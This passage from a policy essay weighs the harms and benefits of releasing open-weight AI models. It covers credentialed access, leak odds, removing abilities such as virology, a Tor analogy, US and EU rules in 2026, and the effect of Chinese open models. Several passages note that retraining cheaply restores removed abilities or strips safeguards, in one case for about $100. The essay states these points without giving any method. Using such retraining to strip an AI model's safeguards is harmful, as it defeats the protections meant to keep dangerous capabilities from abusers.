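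For models that are too risky to publish but scientifically useful, CFG proposes limiting downloads to researchers with credentials, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do. This would preserve much of the safety research that Greenblatt values, but it would exclude self-taught programmers and small clinics, and dissidents could hardly apply without creating the record they are trying to avoid. CFG also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights. Sandboxes suit people who want to study the model, but not those who need to work offline or keep their questions private.

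A model can also leak when only vetted users can download it. If each of *n* approved users has an independent probability *p* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, that is about 10% for 100 users and 63% for 1,000. After a leak, abusers can use the model, but a law-abiding clinic without approval still can't.

Removing a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to make viruses, doesn't affect the dissident and barely affects the rural doctor, but it does hinder vaccine researchers. Greenblatt guesses that filtering out virology might divide the risk by two or three, which would lower his estimate of 100,000 deaths to between 33,000 and 50,000. He thinks better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and it wouldn't affect people who use the model for other work.

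Tse and colleagues mention a newer method that puts selected abilities in separate modules during training, so that the developer can leave them out of the public version. The developer could then give the virology module only to vaccine laboratories. Researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

The equivalent for Tor would be to keep anonymous browsing and drop onion services. The earlier example assumed that 6.7% of users visit onion services, and that abusers make up three-quarters of those visitors and 5% of the other users. Among 100,000 users, dropping onion services would then affect 5,025 of the 9,690 abusers (52%) but only 1,675 of the 90,310 protected users (1.9%).

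In this example, Tor as a whole passes the test if the weighted harm per abuser is less than 9.3 times the benefit per protected user. The limit is one-third for onion services alone and 19 for browsing. If the true ratio is five, Tor passes as a whole but onion services fail, so Tor would do more good without them. A tool can therefore pass as a whole even when part of it fails.

However, this assumes that all protected users benefit equally. The harmless visitors to onion services include people who upload leaked documents to journalists, as well as people reading Facebook. If these visitors gain on average more than 15 times as much as people who only browse, onion services pass too. The example also assumes that the abusers wouldn't move to ordinary websites or build their own version from Tor's public code.

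Developers of open models face the same problem, since people can retrain a model to restore an ability the developer removed. Removing an ability is most useful when it is expensive to restore and few protected users need it. Those conditions seem to fit making viruses better than making nude pictures, since people can cheaply restore the ability to make nude pictures and some use it lawfully.

### Current policy in the United States

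American policy in 2026 exempts open models from the government's main safety review. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the risks of advanced AI, and on 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for voluntary cybersecurity vetting of new models. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) reports the exemption, citing two people who knew about the discussions. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports it, citing three unnamed sources. The White House had not published the plan at the time.

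According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House's AI review plan covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models. The order gives the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. Open models might also face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The exemption may apply only to this plan, because American government testers had helped assess the Chinese open model Kimi K3 the month before.

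Because an open release is irreversible, there is more reason to test open models beforehand than closed ones. Tests of closed models can't show whether the safeguards on a particular open model survive retraining, or whether its developer removed the dangerous data, though a possible defence of the exemption is that they already show roughly what open models will be able to do a few months later.

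The government also promotes open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, mentions an Energy Department initiative to support them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Both describe competition with China as a major benefit of openness, but none of the formulas above includes it.

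### Current law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models, unless the models are among the most powerful. *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights and certain other information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

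The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that an open-source licence isn't a sufficient reason to be excused from these duties.

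The threshold may miss some capable open models. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. If each processor did about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for such chips, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it under these rules only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing the safeguards for $100 takes far less than that, although other laws may apply to what the person does next.

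These duties have carried penalties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

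The Commission says the exemptions recognise that open models support research and innovation. European law therefore treats the benefits of openness as a reason to require less paperwork, but doesn't let developers weigh them against a systemic risk. A developer must still reduce that risk even after showing that a million dissidents need the model.

### What foreign releases change

A developer or government that withholds a model can't stop others from publishing a similar one. Hedlin lists four Chinese models among the most capable open models: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese developers the global default for open weights. An American ban would leave their models online, where abusers could still download them.

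If a Chinese model already gives everyone 90% of what a new American one would, the marginal benefit and marginal harm of releasing the American model both fall by nine-tenths. The ratio *wh* / *b* stays the same, so a release that failed the test before still fails, although it does less damage. "They will get it from China anyway" is an argument for releasing only if it applies more to abusers than to protected users.

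A Chinese model may replace an American one less well for protected users than for abusers. A company may have customers who forbid Chinese software, and a Chinese dissident may not trust a model made by a company that answers to her government. Suppose the Chinese model gives abusers 90% of what the American one would, but gives protected users only half. Releasing the American model then adds a tenth of the harm and half of the benefit that it would if the Chinese model did not exist, so the limit on harm per abuser becomes five times as high. At an abuser share of 6.7%, that limit would rise from about 14 to 70 times the benefit per protected user, with both harm and benefit measured as if there were no Chinese model.

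Hedlin argues that the United States should publish safer open models and spread its safety methods through them. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. This could reduce accidents and casual abuse, because most people use whichever model is popular and convenient. It would do little to stop a determined abuser, who can choose the least safe model available. Some foreign developers also take safety precautions. Z.AI delayed the release of its weights to allow for testing, and Moonshot AI removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

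Governments have some influence over foreign releases. The European rules apply to any company that makes a model available in the Union, including as a download. But a fine has little effect on a developer with no business in Europe, and blocking the official page doesn't remove existing copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the process.

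An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Hedlin thinks it would be easier to reach if both countries published advanced open models, because each would then give up something similar. If China alone had such models, it might see an American safety proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. But the United States would first have to add to the supply of powerful open models, and it couldn't withdraw them if the negotiations failed.
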